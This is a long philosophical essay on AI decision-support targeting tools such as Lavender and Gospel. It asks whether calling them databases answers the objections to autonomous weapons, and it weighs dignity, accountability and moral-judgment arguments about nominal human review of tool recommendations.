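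The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of member states and international law is a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The Act bars police from predicting from a profile alone that a man will commit burglary, but it would not stop an army from nominating him for attack on the same basis. The army would still be bound by the law of armed conflict. If police later used the same software to look for criminals, the Act would apply to that use.

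## Whether "it is only a database" answers the objections

Armed forces often defend their targeting tools by pointing to the people who use them. After the first reports about Lavender, the Israeli military spokesman Nadav Shoshani wrote that the system the Guardian had described was "a mere database that cross-checks existing information" (UPI, 2024). If he is right, the three objections to autonomous weapons may not apply, because a database does not choose whom to kill.

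The defence combines three claims. The military says that no AI predicts who is a fighter, and that its procedures require analysts to check every target independently. It also implies that a database is not a weapon, so its supporters could conclude that objections to weapons can't apply to one. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and different evidence would refute each.

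### Does the software predict who is a fighter?

A database returns what somebody has put into it, whereas a predictive model gives an answer about a person nobody has assessed. So it matters how people were added to Lavender. The military's description is accurate if an analyst entered each person after reading reports about him, but if the software added people because they resembled known members of Hamas, it was making predictions.

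Before the war, Colonel Yoav, who commanded the AI centre of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, described a predictive system in a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University about the fighting of May 2021. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said that one tool "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated, and that it did in seconds what had taken hundreds of investigators weeks. The Jerusalem Post quotes him describing the method, which was to start with a known group, work out its members' close contacts, calculate relevant features and rank the results. The NSA searched for couriers in much the same way.

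The talk doesn't prove that this tool was Lavender. The army could also have retired the tool before October 2023, but its own officer had praised it a year before the military said in April 2024 that it uses no AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". If the army was still using the tool, that statement is hard to reconcile with the talk.

Software can also help without naming anyone. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a system that would indicate areas worth a closer look and leave people to create the target. Armies have used computers in this way for decades. The IDF describes Gospel in a similar way, but a system that suggests which buildings are more likely to have a military link is still making predictions.

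In *Expedient or Reckless*, war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) suggests how both sides could be describing the same program. Elliott thinks people define what a Hamas member looks like in the data, and the software then fills a map or diagram with everyone who fits. On this reading, "database" is a fair name for what the analyst sees, and the software makes its predictions when it fills the map or diagram. Elliott infers this from public descriptions, not from the program itself.

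Technical records would settle whether the system is only a database. Records showing that the software scored each person, or that developers trained it on known members, would refute that claim. Records showing which analyst entered each person, and on what evidence, would support it.

### Do analysts check independently?

Under the military's rule for Gospel, the analyst's check can be only weakly independent of the system's suggestion. The analyst must examine the suggestion in light of the sources behind it, and consider additional sources "to the extent additional sources are relevant". The analyst may therefore sometimes review a suggestion using only the sources that produced it.

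Suppose Gospel proposes a house as a target because a commander's phone spent 40 nights there. An analyst can check the phone records to confirm that the software processed them correctly. But if the commander had given the phone to his brother, the records wouldn't show it. The analyst would need other evidence, such as a photograph or a witness.

Elliott finds it implausible that the army had time to review targets diligently in October 2023. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any time, which would have given each lawyer about 17 minutes per target.

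Cox, a former military lawyer who had reviewed thousands of these files, objected in a published reply that lawyers don't have to review every one. Cox regarded legal review as good practice when staff numbers allow it. Elliott acknowledges that some of the 3,600 targets were probably sites the army had examined before the war. So the pace is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show how carefully anyone checked the targets that came from software.

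Elliott and Cox also disagree about a tool called Fire Factory, which the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan say combines developing a target with planning how to attack it. Elliott thinks intelligence and operations staff should keep these tasks apart, so that the people who strike don't also decide whom to strike. Cox replies that the two staffs have to work closely together, and that separating them would endanger more civilians. Separate offices would not add protection if both read the same output, because a second reviewer helps only by seeing something the first did not.

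Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets that the software proposed. If so, at least some reviews were more than a formality, but he doesn't say how often this happens. If logs recorded analysts routinely approving names without evidence of their own, the claim that they checked independently would be false.

Haste would not excuse an army's failure to check a target if the army had caused the haste. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch argues that a party can't choose a method that leaves no time for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse.

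### Does it matter that a database is not a weapon?

In diplomacy, "it is only a database" does answer the objections. *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond*, published by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, explains that governments don't regard decision-support systems as weapons, so the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons don't cover them.

The law is less clear, because states must review new "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as new weapons. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* argues that Gospel and Fire Factory warrant review as means of warfare because they guide operational decisions. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that software that influences how an army uses its weapons can count as a method. States have not settled the question.

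The moral objections don't depend on this classification. Asaro objects to handing over the decision to kill, Sparrow to deaths for which nobody can be held responsible, and Purves and colleagues to killing without moral judgment. None of these objections requires the system to carry a weapon. An army could hand the decision to kill to a list or spreadsheet if its officers attacked everyone on it.

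A stronger version of the claim relies on the distinction Wood and colleagues draw between software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets, which raise different problems. If Lavender only organises reports that analysts then read, many criticisms of nomination software would not apply to it. But a program can move from one category to the other depending on how officers use it. Space War notes that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of alleged members is in effect a list of potential targets. The military replies that nobody may attack a person merely for being in the database, so the question is again whether officers followed the procedure.

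To save the conceptual claim, its defenders would have to show that an objection depends on something only weapons have. The most likely candidate is a version of the dignity objection in which the wrong is that a machine delivers the fatal blow.

### Influence over the choice of targets

Critics argue that influence over who is attacked matters more than who gives the order or pulls the trigger. In *Use of AI in War*, the computer scientist Hammond accepts that Lavender and Gospel only suggest targets, but writes that if people approve the suggestions without thinking, "the machine is calling the shots".

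The philosopher Kozlovski (2024), in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, argues that hasty approval and opacity cancel out the apparent advantages of keeping a person in the loop. He also quotes Abraham's account of a book in which the head of Unit 8200 calls people a "bottleneck" because they can't produce enough targets. An army that builds a tool for this reason wants it to change what gets attacked.

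A tool's effect on the outcome depends on which targets people would have nominated without it, and their control over the outcome depends partly on which targets they reject. Suppose that four units each strike 100 targets, all of which passed through the same kind of tool.

| Unit (invented figures) | Recommendations | Rejected | Struck | Of those struck, people would have nominated without the tool |
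|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 5 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 105 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| C | 400 | 300 | 100 | 90 |
| D | 400 | 300 | 100 | 10 |

In Unit A, the tool made little difference to who was attacked, even though the reviewers approved nearly everything. In Unit B, 90 of the 100 targets were on the list because of the software, and reviewers removed almost nothing. Unit D's targets also came mostly from the software, but its reviewers rejected three proposals for each one they accepted. Unit C's reviewers did a lot of work and ended up with roughly the list they would have written themselves.

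The number of recommendations reviewers reject is informative only if we also know how many were wrong. Suppose that 15 of Unit B's recommendations and 320 of Unit D's were wrong, and that reviewers rejected only wrong ones. Unit B's reviewers caught 5 of the 15 errors, so the unit struck 10 wrong targets. Unit D's reviewers caught 300 of the 320, so the unit struck 20. Unit D checked far better but still wrongly attacked more people because its tool was worse. An accurate tool can make careless approval less deadly without making it more careful.

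The last column is the hardest to fill in, because nobody observes what people would have done without the tool. They might have found the same target months later. They might have struck 90 other targets instead, in which case the tool changed who died. Or they might have struck nothing, in which case the tool also changed how many people died.

In May 2021, the army attacked 1,500 targets in 11 days. In Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, Kochavi said the army attacked half of the 100 new targets it was producing each day. That comes to at most 550 attacks, or 37% of the total. Yoav said new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" in the same operation, which would be 13% if the army struck them all. The two men may have been counting different things, but by either rough estimate, most of the attacks were on targets from other sources.

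Without the new system, people working at the earlier rate of 50 targets a year would have found one or two in 11 days, though the new division's staff may explain part of the difference. Kochavi's figure doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other half of the targets, since commanders may not have got to them.

There is no count for the later war, but two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post, in an investigation that the NZ Herald republished, that Gospel refilled the army's supply of targets quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a pause. If so, the tool affected how long the army could keep bombing at that pace as well as which buildings it hit.

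### People decide something in both cases

"A human decided" is true of autonomous weapons too. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches a limited area for enemy radars. People choose the type of target, the area and the time, and Harpy finds the particular radar. Its defenders can correctly say that a commander decided to destroy the radars in that area.

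Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, finds a similar series of human decisions behind a tool like the one +972 described. Before the tool produces any names, people decide which class of person they may lawfully attack, which method will sort the population, and which features the method will use. Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets applies at each of these stages, not only when an operator looks at a name.

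| What has to be decided | Harpy | Tool with a real review | Tool with a nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | People | People | People |
| Features that identify it | Developers | Developers and the training data | Developers and the training data |
| Which particular person or object | The weapon | People, from the tool's proposals | The tool |
| Main protection against a mistake | Limits on area, time and target type | Reviewers' own evidence | Little beyond the tool's accuracy |

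When the review is nominal, the people in charge make the same kind of decision as when they launch an autonomous weapon. They approve a general rule, such as "men who score above this number", and a machine applies it to individuals.

The general rule may settle less here than it does for Harpy, because engineers can say what a radar is, but it is less clear who is an "operative". One of Abraham's sources asked whether the term covers a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who used to belong and has left. A commander who orders attacks on "operatives" leaves such cases open, and the features and threshold that developers gave the software determine how they are classified.

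Blanchard and Bruun see a different danger in each technology. The user of an autonomous weapon judges an attack in advance and from a distance, so circumstances may have changed by the time the weapon strikes. The user of a targeting tool judges a particular target, but relies on information that the software has filtered and that may be wrong. Blanchard and Bruun consider the tool's effect on the human role more complex and wide-ranging than the weapon's.

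In the worst case, they write, a tool becomes a de facto autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves its output. Besides the software, they say, this depends on whether the tool connects directly to a weapon, who has authority to approve an attack, and how much the organisation's procedures slow the step from recommendation to strike. Gospel is their example of a system that could become automated in practice while a person still formally authorises each attack.

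### Informers and analysts influence targets too

A good reply to the argument from influence is that human sources also determine whom armies attack. The Israeli military lists them among the intelligence it uses. Suppose an informer tells an officer that a stranger in a certain flat commands a rocket squad. The officer had never heard of the man and would not otherwise have nominated him. The nomination depends entirely on the informer, yet few people would conclude that the officer had wrongly handed over the decision. So influence alone can't make a tool objectionable.

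A machine may also be a better source than a human informer, who may want money or revenge. One Israeli officer quoted in a Prindle Institute commentary (2024) trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier grieving the recent loss of a friend. People are not necessarily more critical of human advice, either. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers about equally often on the advice of a human analyst and an AI. Anyone who objects to the tool but not to the informer has to explain the difference.

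One possible difference between a human analyst and software is that an officer can question the analyst. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* holds that analysts who follow professional standards should be able to say how credible their sources are, what remains uncertain and what else could explain the evidence. Software can increasingly answer questions too. Palantir claims that users of MetaConstellation, its platform for combining sensor data, can ask it in plain language to clarify its output. But a language model's explanation of another model's score is itself a prediction, and may not describe how that model produced the score.

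Human sources can be opaque too. Human Rights Watch distinguishes opacity inside the model from opacity caused by secrecy, poor documentation or lack of time. An officer approving a strike faces the same obstacle whether the army hides an informer's identity or a tool's data. But somebody in the army can usually question the informer, whereas a complex model's output may have no explanation that a person could assess.

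People can also be held responsible for their errors. An army can dismiss an analyst, stop paying an informer or prosecute either of them for lying. The Prindle Institute's commentary points out that a computer is not an agent and can't bear responsibility for the deaths it contributes to. An essay in Responsible Statecraft treats a person who can be "identified, interrogated, and held to account" as a basic condition of lethal force. Still, commanders oversee the use of a recommendation system and developers build it, so people may be able to answer for its errors even though the software can't.

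The most important difference for the reviewer is that an informer who saw a man carry rockets into a flat supplies a fact to compare with photographs, while a score of 87 does not. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that an explicit statement of a model's certainty could make targeting more transparent, but adds that analysts and commanders must understand how the model arrived at both the target and the certainty. Without that understanding, they know only how often the tool is right. One of the officers who used Lavender said that "mistakes were treated statistically", meaning that nobody had to know whether the machine was right about a particular man as long as it was right often enough.

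These differences are matters of degree. A tool that shows a reviewer the intercepted calls behind each name is easier to check than an anonymous tip, and an officer who bombs a house on an unexamined tip also acts wrongly. But even when officers approve targets without checking, an analyst who recommends a target has at least had to form a view of that person, whereas nobody may have done so for a target scored by a tool. The people who built the tool made judgments about other people and about features in general.

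Officers told +972 that the army treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". An army may reasonably rely on one analyst's judgment in place of another's, but in this case there may have been no judgment to rely on.

### When a tool is in effect the selector

A tool has in effect selected a target if it nominated that person or object and nobody then formed an independent judgment about them before the strike. An independent judgment requires evidence from outside the tool, competence, time and permission to refuse. A signature or a check only that the target is a man is not enough.

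A tool can select a target without influencing which targets are attacked. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank has selected it even if its operators would have chosen the same tank. Likewise, the tool selected Unit A's targets if nobody had examined them, even though people would have nominated most of them anyway. Influence shows how much the selection changed who was attacked. In Unit B, most of the people attacked would not otherwise have been nominated.

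If the officers' accounts are right, Lavender selected the men whom they approved after checking only their sex. If analysts followed the military's procedure and had evidence that could have contradicted the tool, Lavender did not select the targets. Maven probably did not select the site at Minab, which seems to have already been on a list for a long time. Barisha is harder to classify because it is unclear how much the commander could see of the vehicle that Maven had found.

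The answer can therefore change from one strike to the next. On the same night, one officer could use a tool as a reference and investigate a name for hours, while a colleague approves fifty names without opening a file.

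## Whether the dignity objection concerns who decides or who kills

Suppose that all fifty men whose names the officer approved without opening a file were fighters whom the army could lawfully attack. According to the dignity objection, the attacks could still have wronged them because of the part a machine played in their deaths. Its proponents disagree about which part matters. Some object that a machine kills the victim, some that no person decided he should die, and some that his attackers treated him as a set of data. With an autonomous weapon, all three usually occur, so its critics have rarely had to choose among them. With a targeting tool, a person still drops the bomb, so whether the objection applies depends on which of the three is the wrong.

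### Three versions of the objection

Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argues that death by machine is itself degrading. An enemy soldier loses his legal protection against attack but keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity, so it still matters how he dies. People understand their lives as stories in which the ending matters, and being killed by a machine is a bad ending. The victim can't appeal to his killer's humanity or hope for mercy. Heyns accepts that few targets in modern war could make such an appeal anyway, but thinks that ruling it out would make the world bleaker, even for people who only fear an attack. According to the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), some governments in the Geneva talks have taken up his claim that such weapons violate their victims' dignity.

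Asaro's argument is about the decision to kill. He says a commander can pass the authority to use force down the chain of command, but only to another responsible person, whom the commander must then supervise. A machine can't bear responsibility, so nobody can pass the authority to it. Asaro also thinks the law requires soldiers to consider the lives an attack would take. He therefore denies that telling fighters from civilians is just a sorting task, which a machine might one day do better than a soldier.

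Heyns agrees, and adds that nobody has the authority to kill without thinking about it, so nobody can delegate that authority to a machine. He compares autonomous weapons to laws that impose the death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria. Many people regard such laws as violations of the right to life, because the legislature has decided in advance and no judge can consider the particular defendant.

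Heyns argues that an attack in war must be legal and that a human being must also think it warranted. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety in December 1943, when an autonomous weapon that applied the law perfectly would have shot it down.

A third version, in Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016), starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject". Even in war, soldiers must recognise what makes a particular enemy a legitimate target, and accept that he might turn out not to be one. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, nobody does this, so the killing seems deeply disrespectful.

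But Sparrow sees a problem with this argument, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and that officer may respect the enemy as much as one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow therefore falls back on a weaker argument, that what counts as respect depends partly on convention and most people already think sending a robot to kill someone treats that person "like vermin". His evidence is a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill people.

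Campaigners say instead that the disrespect lies in treating people as data. Human Rights Watch objects to algorithms that "reduce people to data points", and Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* argues that this is inherent in autonomous weapons that target people. Bonnie Docherty, whom Symons quotes in *Banning killer robots*, says that such weapons would turn human lives into numerical values and their targets into objects.

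### Four ways to kill the same man

In four hypothetical cases, the same kind of missile kills the same man in the same house. He really does command a rocket squad, and the army may lawfully attack him.

1. An officer reads the reports about him, compares them with photographs and decides to attack. A pilot fires the missile.
2. The officer does the same work and makes the same decision, but sends a drone that recognises the man's face and fires without further instruction.
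3. A scoring tool puts him on a list. An officer approves the name after checking only that it belongs to a man, and a pilot fires.
4. A drone carries the scoring software, finds him and fires. Nobody has read anything about him.

The table shows which versions of the objection apply to each case.

| Version | Person selects, person fires | Person selects, machine fires | Machine selects, person fires | Machine selects and fires |
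|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by machine is degrading | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person must make the decision | No | No, if the decision is recent | Yes | Yes |
| Sending a robot treats people like vermin | No | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Using data reduces people to objects | Depends on the officer's evidence | Depends on the officer's evidence | Yes | Yes |

If death by machine is what degrades the victim, the objection doesn't apply to targeting tools. This view also implies, oddly, that the army wrongs a man if an officer studies his file for a week and leaves the last step to a drone, but not if nobody studies the file and a pilot presses the button. If either man has a complaint, it seems to be the second. Even Heyns seems to accept part of this. He writes that a machine using facial recognition doesn't itself distinguish fighters from civilians, because a person has already identified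 the target, though he adds that the time between launch and attack may matter.

If the wrong is that no person made the decision, the objection applies to decision-support tools only when human review is nominal. The pilot's role in the third case doesn't answer the objection, because the pilot decides how to hit the house and not whether the man should die. Killing by remote control therefore differs from killing that an algorithm decides, since a drone operator on another continent may have chosen the victim, while a pilot directly overhead may be carrying out a choice made only by software.

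The dignity objection doesn't apply to a tool whose users actually make the decision. Asaro himself says this. He thinks that if software could tell fighters from civilians better than any soldier, armies should use it to help soldiers decide.

Sparrow's claim about vermin depends on what people find disrespectful, and he supports it with evidence about robots. People may feel the same about a human pilot who bombs targets from a computer's list, but a survey about robots can't show that.

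The complaint about data seems to transfer most easily to targeting tools, since they use only data, but it would also apply to an officer in the first case who chose the man from a spreadsheet of phone records without any AI. Intelligence services have always turned people into files, and an officer who reads a file carefully is trying to learn about the person it describes. If any use of data to choose a target were degrading, armies would have to give up most of their intelligence, including the information they use to decide whom to spare.

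A narrower and more plausible complaint is that the attackers acted on the data without anyone asking what it showed about this man. The wrong is then that nobody considered him, which is Asaro's objection again. The data makes this easier, because people can act on a score without understanding it.

The man's family complicates all four cases. Nobody selected his wife and children as targets, and in the first case the officer may know little about them beyond their number. Heyns thinks an autonomous weapon treats such people as objects even more clearly than it does its target. Asaro's argument requires somebody to weigh their lives against the purpose of the attack. A commander who applies a fixed allowance of civilian deaths, of the kind the Israeli officers described and the military denies, has weighed those lives once for everyone, like a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory.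 That is wrong in the same way whether a person or a machine identified the target.

### Dignity and decision support

Two writers have applied the objection directly to decision support, and they reach opposite conclusions. C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired American colonel who taught military ethics, begins *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, with a machine that passes judgment in court. It might consider more evidence than a human judge, but it couldn't put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. Even a correct judgment would be impersonal and fixed in advance, and he thinks leaving life-and-death decisions to such a machine would be worse still.

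Pfaff concludes that people who make the decision to kill, or who act on a decision-support system's output, "maintain respect" for those affected. But acting on an output is different from deciding to kill, and the officer in the third case only acts on an output. Pfaff recognises that even a partly autonomous system takes over some of the decision, so it comes between the attacker and the target and may even break their relationship. He doesn't say how much of the decision a machine can take over before the relationship breaks.

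Pfaff also offers a defence of AI that would apply where human review is only nominal. It relies on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that if a rule sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages them, those who follow it can be said to act for that person's sake. By this reasoning, if AI makes attacks more precise and puts nobody at greater risk, using it respects the people it might harm, even if a machine makes every decision.

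Targeting tools are unlikely to meet this condition, because they change who is at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts working alone would wrongly kill 100 civilians, and that analysts who approve a tool's list would wrongly kill 60. If the analysts would never have suspected 45 of those 60 on their own, the tool has spared 85 people and killed 45 who would otherwise have lived. A journalist whose travel resembles a courier's, for example, is in more danger with the tool than without it. The lower total may justify using the tool, but an army can't justify it to the journalist as being for his benefit.

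Agenjo argues in *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) that Israel's use of Lavender violated human dignity in two ways. The army reduced people to probabilities by scoring everybody in Gaza, and it bypassed human judgment because its officers barely reviewed the names. One officer said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from stamping his approval. Agenjo compares this to a life sentence with no possibility of release, which courts have found to violate dignity because it leaves no room for the person to change.

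The part of this argument about bypassed judgment is stronger than the part about scoring. If the scoring itself violated people's dignity, the army wronged about 2.3 million people, nearly all of whom it never attacked. They may well have a complaint about surveillance, but it differs from the complaint of a man killed without anybody considering his case. Agenjo's point about bypassed judgment is much closer to that man's complaint. It rests on the officers' account of hurried checks, which the military disputes, and it would fail for any strike in which analysts followed the official procedure. Agenjo doesn't need to show that a machine killed anybody, because he argues that humans were no longer making the decision by the time the bomb fell.

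### Long-range weapons and soldiers nobody considered

Paul Scharre, an American writer on autonomous weapons whom Pfaff quotes, finds the dignity objection bizarre. He argues that no legal or moral tradition gives soldiers a right to a dignified death at their enemies' hands, and that a fighter hit by a bomb can't know whether a person or a machine chose him as the target.

The second point is weaker than it looks, since people can wrong someone who never finds out. A judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin has wronged him, even though the verdict is correct and the man believes the judge weighed the evidence. Sparrow gives the example of soldiers who mutilate the enemy dead, which causes the dead no suffering but which most people regard as a war crime because it is disrespectful.

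The comparison with a judge has limits, because soldiers don't owe their enemies a trial. They may shell a trench without thinking about anyone in it, and bomb a barracks where everyone is asleep. Artillery and bombing have killed enormous numbers of people whom nobody considered individually. If such attacks are compatible with dignity, it is hard to see why an attack on someone whom only a machine has considered would not be. For this reason, *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's article of the same main title, argues that the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is "illusory".

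This defeats any version of the objection that requires someone to consider each victim individually, but neither Asaro nor Heyns requires that much. Asaro asks for a considered human decision in every use of force, and a single use may kill many people. Heyns writes that someone must deliberate at some point in the process leading to an attack, but not necessarily about every release of force. The artillery officer can satisfy both. The officer is shelling the trench because enemy soldiers are using it, and has considered whether that is true and whether it justifies the attack.

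An attack on a named man at home needs a different reason, because nothing about the house makes the people in it legitimate targets. The army's reason is that this particular man is a fighter. If only a model has assessed whether he is one, no person has considered the reason for the attack, so the comparison with artillery doesn't excuse it.

A defender of the tool could reply that the artillery officer also relies on a generalisation, since "people in enemy trenches are soldiers" is the same kind of claim as "people with high scores are fighters". Both might be right nine times out of ten. But the artillery officer knows why the generalisation usually holds and can recognise when it doesn't, such as when someone raises a white flag or refugees shelter in the trench. An officer who sees only a name and a score can't notice exceptions. The difference would be much smaller for a tool that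 showed its reasons, or one that found tanks in satellite images, because the reason for attacking is visible in the picture.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to explain why autonomous weapons differ from long-range ones. They treat war as governed by a kind of contract. Soldiers on each side serve institutions that protect their own people, and to make this possible they give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who do the same in return. But they argue that people can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties, which requires understanding the value of a human life. A machine can't understand this, however well it follows the rules. A soldier who accepts that enemy soldiers may target him hasn't accepted that they may pass the job to a robot, just as a client who lets her accountant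 see her financial records hasn't given him permission to send them to another firm.

Skerker and colleagues argue that a missile officer on a submarine doesn't wrong the enemy soldiers his missile kills, because he makes the targeting decision himself and is capable of grappling with what it means, even if he never sees the result. They therefore think the wrong lies in the choice of target, not in the distance or the weapon.

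The implications of their argument are less clear for an officer who approves a tool's list without reading it. They say what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the person uses it. The officer has that capacity, so perhaps the approval is enough. But their examples suggest otherwise. They say a business executive can't transfer his authority to negotiate to his seven-year-old daughter, and he would surely be doing so if he signed whatever she chose.

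Skerker and colleagues also concede that a simple weapon isn't an agent, so the person using it does the killing. Their argument is about sophisticated future weapons that could follow the rules of war as well as soldiers do. A program that only scores phone records is more like the simple weapon, and on that view the officer has targeted the man with an unreliable instrument. The contract covers soldiers and irregular fighters who wear uniforms and carry their arms openly. Most of the people on a list like Lavender's are outside it, and civilians listed by mistake never agreed to be attacked by anybody. The argument explains well why a soldier might resent being hunted by a robot, but it supports an objection to targeting tools less than Asaro's does.

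### Whether saving civilians matters more

Leonard Kahn accepts that killing by autonomous weapons may offend against dignity but denies that this settles whether to use them. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), he imagines an officer fighting a just war who must capture an important position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, whereas a very advanced autonomous weapon would almost never do so. Kahn thinks dignity permits using the weapon in that case, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities against civilians. In a third case, a well-behaved company is available, but the weapon is even better at sparing civilians, and Kahn again thinks the officer must use it.

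Leonard Kahn reaches this conclusion by distinguishing two levels of dignity. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture, enslavement and attacks on civilians, seriously damage people's ability to live self-directed lives. Showing contempt for enemy soldiers by sending a machine violates only non-basic dignity, because the contempt itself doesn't damage that ability. If an army can't avoid both kinds of violation, it must avoid violating basic dignity. Kahn admits that he states this priority "rather dogmatically".

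The ranking is plausible when the choice is between insulting fighters and killing civilians. But in Kahn's cases, the officer must choose between unaided soldiers and an unaided machine. A targeting tool offers a third option, in which software helps people find mistakes but people still decide. Asaro makes the same point about any machine that outperforms soldiers. If the army has time for a real review, and the review doesn't make the results worse, Kahn's argument supports using the tool but gives no reason to make the review a formality.

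The conflict returns if careful review leads to more civilian deaths, for example by delaying an attack on a rocket squad about to fire. It would also arise if reviewers overrode the tool's right answers more often than its wrong ones. Human reviewers can be harsher than the software they review, as the Utah judges were in the bail experiment. Kahn would then accept the nominal review, and I think he would be right if the difference in civilian deaths were large. But the army would have to show that the difference was real, and no published evidence does so for any targeting tool. This argument wouldn't justify nominal review for an army that simply wanted more targets.

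Sparrow's appeal to public opinion is the easiest argument for sceptics to override. They can accept that widespread revulsion is some reason not to use a weapon, because ignoring what people find degrading is disrespectful. But respecting people's attitudes seems a weaker duty than respecting their lives. If a weapon that most people found repellent would save many civilians, those civilians would have a stronger claim than the people it repelled. Attitudes can also change, and people may stop finding targeting tools offensive in countries whose armies use them routinely.

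### What a reviewer would have to do

If the wrong is that nobody considered the victim, armies need to know what considering him involves. Pfaff gives the most useful standard in a footnote, where he says that the person who decides must understand that the target is another person and consider reasons not to harm him. He argues that a machine may learn to recognise ever more relevant facts, but it would be considering reasons to harm, not reasons to refrain.

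A check of the target's sex fails this test because it leaves out every reason not to attack a man on the list. He may never have been a fighter, he may have left the group, or he may be wounded or trying to surrender. To consider these possibilities, a reviewer has to know what the army thinks the man did or what role it thinks he has, and look for evidence against it. The reviewer doesn't need to know his life story. Skerker and colleagues think that a soldier can feel the weight of a killing without knowing the victim's biography, as long as the soldier understands that the victim is a human being of equal moral value.

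A reviewer who confirms that the man is a fighter shows that the attack may be lawful, but Heyns also requires that, as far as possible, someone conclude that force is really necessary in this case. The reviewer or the commander therefore needs the authority not only to reject mistakes but also to make Stigler's choice and spare a man who is correctly on the list, for example because he is too junior to be worth killing or because his children are in the house.

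Several people can share this work. The analyst and the commander in the Israeli military's procedure could together consider everything that matters, but not if the analyst left the question of whether to kill the man to the commander, who assumed the analyst had settled it. Their judgment also has to be current. If the man has moved out, or his sister's family has moved in, an approval from three weeks earlier does not cover the attack as it would now take place.

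A reviewer who does this has thought about the man before the attack, even if software was the first to suggest him. The same would be true if an informer had suggested him. The reviewer may still kill a civilian by mistake, which would be terrible, but the dignity objection wouldn't apply.

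## Whether human approval supplies the moral judgment that machines lack

A reviewer who has studied a man's file carefully may still kill him for a bad reason, such as revenge. The judgment objection covers this because it concerns the minds of those who kill. According to just war theory, the moral tradition on when and how people may fight, soldiers must be able to understand moral reasons and act on them. Purves and colleagues argue that machines can't do this. The people who review a tool's recommendations can, so the objection applies to these tools only if reviewers fail to use this ability when they approve a recommendation.

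### Rules and reasons

Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the argument about rules in two premises. The first is that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if somebody could reduce that judgment to a complete list of principles, because programmers give machines step-by-step instructions. The second is that nobody can write such a list. The philosopher John McDowell, one of the main authorities for the second premise, argued that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases.

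In *War and Technology*, French recounts a case from the American intervention in Somalia in 1992. Superiors ordered a Marine colonel, Michael Campbell, to destroy three enemy tanks outside a poor settlement. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards it, and his crews urgently asked to fire first. Campbell refused, perhaps only on instinct. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out and ran home. The enemy had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them. French asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt if an AI system had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets.

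That identification would have been correct, since they were enemy tanks. But one story can't show that instinct is usually a better guide than the rule. In another case, the same hesitation could have led to the deaths of the soldiers around him.

The blog's main reply is that machine learning makes the first premise doubtful, because a program can work out principles from many sample cases without anyone writing them down. This reply has become stronger as developers have moved to training decision-support software on data. But a tool like Lavender learns from examples of who belongs to an armed group, not of when killing a member is justified. Machine learning may one day produce moral judgment, but it hasn't done so in a tool that only predicts membership.

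The argument about reasons would hold even if a machine made the same decisions as a good soldier. In a passage quoted in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021), Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopath who joins an army defending its country. He follows orders, spares civilians and uses no more force than the rules allow, but he never treats the suffering he causes as a reason not to act. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine. On most plausible accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which a machine probably can't have without consciousness.

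Purves and colleagues think that there is a strong moral reason against using autonomous weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### Technology that is not a weapon

They also hoped that their argument wouldn't condemn useful machines such as driverless cars, which may occasionally have to "choose" whom to hit. They distinguish these cars from autonomous weapons because people build cars for peaceful purposes, and because cars rarely face lethal choices, whereas autonomous weapons face them routinely.

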